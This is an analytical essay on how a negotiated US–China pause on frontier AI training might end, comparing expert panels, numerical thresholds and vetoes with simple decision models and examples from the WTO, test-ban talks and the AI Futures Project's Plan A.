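The premise about bias is the strongest, because a panel's rules can limit bias in only one direction. Suppose a panel of twelve, six from each country, needs nine votes to approve a restart. At least three members from each country must agree, so neither country's experts can force a restart alone. But any four members can block one, so the rule doesn't protect a government from experts who delay a restart out of bias.

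The United States and China have both accepted binding decisions by expert panels in trade disputes, so the claim that rivals can accept only a number is too strong. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel's ruling takes effect, subject to appeal, unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it. But the United States came to believe that the WTO's appeal judges were exceeding their authority, and it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. Governments can evidently accept a binding panel and later disable it, even when only trade is at stake.

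### Four criteria and their order

Finke sets out four criteria for judging a condition that would loosen limits on AI:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies or governments try to game it
- preservation of sovereignty, which includes leaving each government a plausible way out if its view of AI changes
- verifiability, or whether all parties can tell that the condition has come true
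- precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements

He suggests this order of importance, with accuracy first and verifiability third. The table gives his grades for four of the conditions he considers. He uses "preparedness" to mean everything that reduces the risks of AI, including alignment research, plans for mass unemployment, and a consensus or verdict of experts.

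| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The order depends on the assumption that the governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Finke argues that governments this afraid care less about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He cites the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, who accepted international inspections they might otherwise have found too intrusive.

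But that treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union, whose rivalry is the closer parallel, did not have to accept them. Fear of nuclear war had not made verification a minor concern for these two countries. In 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, they still could not agree on a number of test-ban inspections between three and seven a year.

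Governments that distrust each other more than Finke assumes might treat verifiability as a minimum requirement. However accurate a condition is, a government that can't tell whether it has come true has to take somebody's word for it. A distrustful government might therefore reject every condition it couldn't check and choose the most accurate of the rest. If it required the top grade for verifiability, only the fixed date and the absence of incidents in the table would remain, although Finke considers preparedness more accurate than either. Two governments could reason correctly in this way and still agree on a test that neither thought was a good guide to safety.

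The size of the American lead also matters. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and he thinks a larger gap would allow more emphasis on accuracy. If the gap closed, each government would have more to fear from a test it couldn't check.

### Why governments might resist honest experts

Finke gives two reasons why governments might resist even an unbiased council of experts. A government might weigh the dangers differently from the council, for example by worrying more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control. The governments as a group might also be more or less cautious than the council. They would see either difference as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join.

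Setting a number would expose these disagreements before the governments signed, rather than years later as in the whaling dispute, though it would not remove them.

The governments could reduce this risk by giving the experts a narrower question. A council asked to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, would have to consider nearly every dispute about AI. Finke's alternative is a list of specific problems for researchers to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Rival experts can check a proof far more easily than a forecast. One possible problem is building an AI system with mathematically proven limits on its behaviour, though Finke notes that many developers treat this as intractable.

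Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which the parties establish a new organisation to propose the final list of conditions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

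Finke's plan is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to studying the ozone layer before they agreed to restrict anything. The plan would restrict AI from the start, and only the conditions for loosening the restrictions would come later. Experts would draft these conditions and governments would decide whether to approve them, a step meant to prevent conditions that are too strict or too lax. But by the time governments decided, each would know more about which conditions favoured it.

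### Who judges a safety case

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also leaves the details of a restart for later. In an online discussion, one supporter defended this choice, saying that the governing body could make judgment calls once developers began to produce credible safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The supporter thought that anything more specific would be guesswork, and that the people who eventually face the decision will know more than anyone drafting a treaty now.

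A defender of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, replied that a body approving new models on this basis would roughly amount to Plan A. The defender thought people could already say something about which safety cases might work, and would accept those based on control, meaning arguments that developers can keep a model from doing serious harm even if they can't trust its aims. Another complaint was that the draft would slow research on making present kinds of AI safe, and so lacked a good way to end the pause.

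Both speakers wanted someone to judge safety cases before training went further. They disagreed about how soon developers should build more capable models, and therefore about how much to learn from such models before solving alignment. Such disagreement is a problem for any panel, because even honest members may split if some accept control as sufficient and others require proof of alignment. A government could then predict the verdict from the list of members.

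Other proposals are also clearer about the need for confidence than about who must have it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global halt that would last, perhaps for decades, until the field reaches "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) does say who would decide. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs, and developers would have to present a safety case at each checkpoint. This could work for a single American project because Congress can create a board and enforce its decisions, but no legislature has that power over both the United States and China.

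### Plan A and its restart

Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The AI Futures Project considers it plausible enough to aim for, and expects superintelligence to arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

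In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029 and halt large-scale AI research for about six months while they negotiate. Companies then resume training under joint regulation. According to Gan, the governments pause again in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* dates the pause in software progress to about 2030 rather than 2035.

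Neither restart depends on a numeric test. The plan is based on "total research transparency", under which frontier companies disclose their algorithms and give others access to their models. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the authors as saying that if one side dislikes something the other is doing, the two will talk about it and perhaps ban it. The year 2040 therefore seems to be when the governments in the story are ready to proceed, rather than an expiry date they fixed in advance.

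One episode in the scenario shows how such talks might go. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, which would undermine safety cases based on testing beforehand. Chinese regulators think the research is acceptable, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

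*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty should replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. The critic asks whether the plan amounts to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The comparison fits because the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival can easily threaten them, so that neither country can keep its computing power if the deal collapses. The critic suspects that the plan lacks a procedure because any rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. Neither power would want to give other countries a tiebreaking vote.

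One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that governments would be better off with a deal than without one, even if they had to muddle through case by case. That is a fair defence of the plan as an improvement on an uncontrolled race, but a government deciding whether to sign would also want to know how it could get out of a pause, and the reply does not cover that.

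Transparency could make a panel easier to trust. *AI 2040 transparency plan* predicts that public discussion of safety cases will be very well informed if companies disclose their research, but not if they keep their algorithms secret. With disclosure, outside researchers could check a panel's reasoning, and a biased verdict would be harder to defend. But the leading country would also reveal methods its rival could use.

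The plan calls for controlled progress rather than a complete halt, partly because of doubts that a halt would last. Even a well-run halt, on this view, would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and be followed by another dangerous race. But the plan also becomes more dangerous to abandon over time. According to Forethought, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so it would be about 10,000 times as great by the time of the restart. If the deal then broke down, AI could improve much faster than it would have without a pause. A panel that reported "not yet" in 2038 would be asking both governments to wait while that risk increased.

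### Choosing between bias and error

A simple model shows when a government should prefer a number to a panel. Suppose that it gains 10 from a sound agreement and nothing from no agreement. It loses 30 if a biased panel lets its rival benefit, and 20 if a number permits unsafe training. If b is the chance that the panel is biased and e is the chance that the number is wrong, the two options are worth

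panel: 10 × (1 − b) − 30 × b = 10 − 40b

number: 10 × (1 − e) − 20 × e = 10 − 30e

The government will accept the panel if b, the chance that the panel is biased, is below 1/4, and will accept the number if e, the chance that the number is wrong, is below 1/3. It will prefer the number if e is less than 4/3 of b. For example, if it puts b at 20 percent and e at 25 percent, the panel is worth 2 and the number 2.5, so it chooses the number even though it thinks the number is more likely to fail.

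The answer changes with the stakes.

| Change to the example | Accepts the panel if the chance of bias is below | Accepts the number if its error rate is below | Prefers the number if its error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 33% | 1.33 times the chance of bias |
| Bias costs 90, because the race is close | 10% | 33% | 3.33 times the chance of bias |
| Unsafe training costs 90 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 times the chance of bias |
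| A sound agreement is worth 30 | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times the chance of bias |

A government will therefore lean towards a numerical threshold if it mainly fears its rival, and towards a panel if it mainly fears the technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among those most afraid of the technology, and its *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. If the harm from unsafe training were rated 1,000 instead of 20, a government would accept a threshold only if the threshold's error rate were below 1 percent.

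The model flatters the panel by assuming that unbiased experts never make mistakes. Suppose instead that an unbiased panel wrongly approves unsafe training 10 percent of the time, at a cost of 20. With a 10 percent chance of bias, the panel is worth

0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) − 0.1 × 30 = 3.3

A numerical threshold would have to be wrong about 22 percent of the time to be as bad as the panel. With a 20 percent chance of bias, the panel is worth −0.4 to the government, which would therefore prefer no agreement. The panel's main advantage is that it might catch dangers the threshold misses, but it would have to catch quite a few to make up for even a modest suspicion of bias.

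The two governments also have to accept the same test. Suppose both think the number has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, but one sees a 5 percent chance that the panel will be biased and the other sees a 30 percent chance. Both value the number at 1, but the first government values the panel at 8 and the second values it at −2. They can agree only on the number, although the first thinks the panel would be far better. If both thought the number had a 35 percent chance of being wrong, they couldn't agree on either test.

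These probabilities are guesses, and a government's stated suspicion may be a bargaining tactic. A numerical threshold can also be biased if one government chose the measure to suit itself.

### Vetoes and the value of delay

A veto removes much of the danger of a panel that favours an early restart, because a government can refuse. But if the pause continues until both governments agree to end it, the veto creates another danger, because deadlock benefits whoever gains from delay.

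Suppose that a panel unanimously finds training safe, and that another year of pause would leave the leading country 3 units worse off and the country behind 2 units better off. If the country behind has a veto, it has reason to use it whatever the panel reports. The leader could offer it a trade concession worth 2.5 units, which would leave both better off than a year's delay. The finding would still matter, but the country behind would be consenting in return for the concession. If it stood to gain 4 units from the delay, the leader would not be willing to offer enough.

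Now suppose the pause expires unless both governments renew it. The leader can let it lapse without offering anything in return. The trailing country would have to offer the leader at least 3 for another year, which is more than the year is worth to it. The panel's evidence and the governments' interests are the same, but the advantage now lies with the government that wants to resume. Finke's five-year agreement has this weakness, because a government eager to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension.

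Delay can benefit either the country leading in AI or the one behind. A low compute cap can preserve the leader's advantage. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads the United States in areas including batteries, electricity production and industrial robots. If these strengths kept growing during a pause, China might be content to wait even if it trailed in AI.

The Plan A author who answered the critique observed that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader does. So the leader will probably be the one that needs persuading to sign. It may insist on a date, a number or a favourable default because it expects its rival to be less eager to end the pause than to begin it.

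### Panels that decide and panels that advise

Governments would accept an advisory panel more readily, as they did in the test-ban talks and the ozone treaty. It couldn't break a deadlock between two governments with vetoes, but it could make a veto more embarrassing, particularly if the vetoing country's own experts had voted to resume.

The governments could give a panel more influence by letting its finding change the default. Training might remain paused until the panel found it safe, and then resume unless both governments objected. A government that wanted more delay would have to persuade its rival, much as a government that loses a WTO case must persuade the winner to reject the ruling. The two governments could still overrule the panel together, but the panel would decide whenever they disagreed. A government that feared a biased panel would therefore have almost as much reason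 to refuse this arrangement as a fully binding one.

The two governments could instead make the panel's approval necessary but not sufficient to restart training. The experts could then block a restart that both governments wanted, and either government could block one that the experts approved. This arrangement protects best against unsafe training but worst against endless delay. It would suit the governments if both thought a premature restart far worse than a decade of delay.

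Scher and his colleagues now propose leaving more to governments. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an earlier draft in which a new international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor chips. The version published that November relies more on the United States and China to do the checking themselves. Governments given this large a role in routine inspections are unlikely to agree to let outsiders decide when the pause ends.

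Even an advisory panel would need members whose governments listened to them. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the people who know most about testing AI models often lack regulatory or political authority. These experts might agree on a safety finding in Geneva and then fail to convince the officials needed to act on it.

The experts might also fail to agree. Finke suggests that researchers begin by surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which dangers they see and how best to address them. He expects that a survey now would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.
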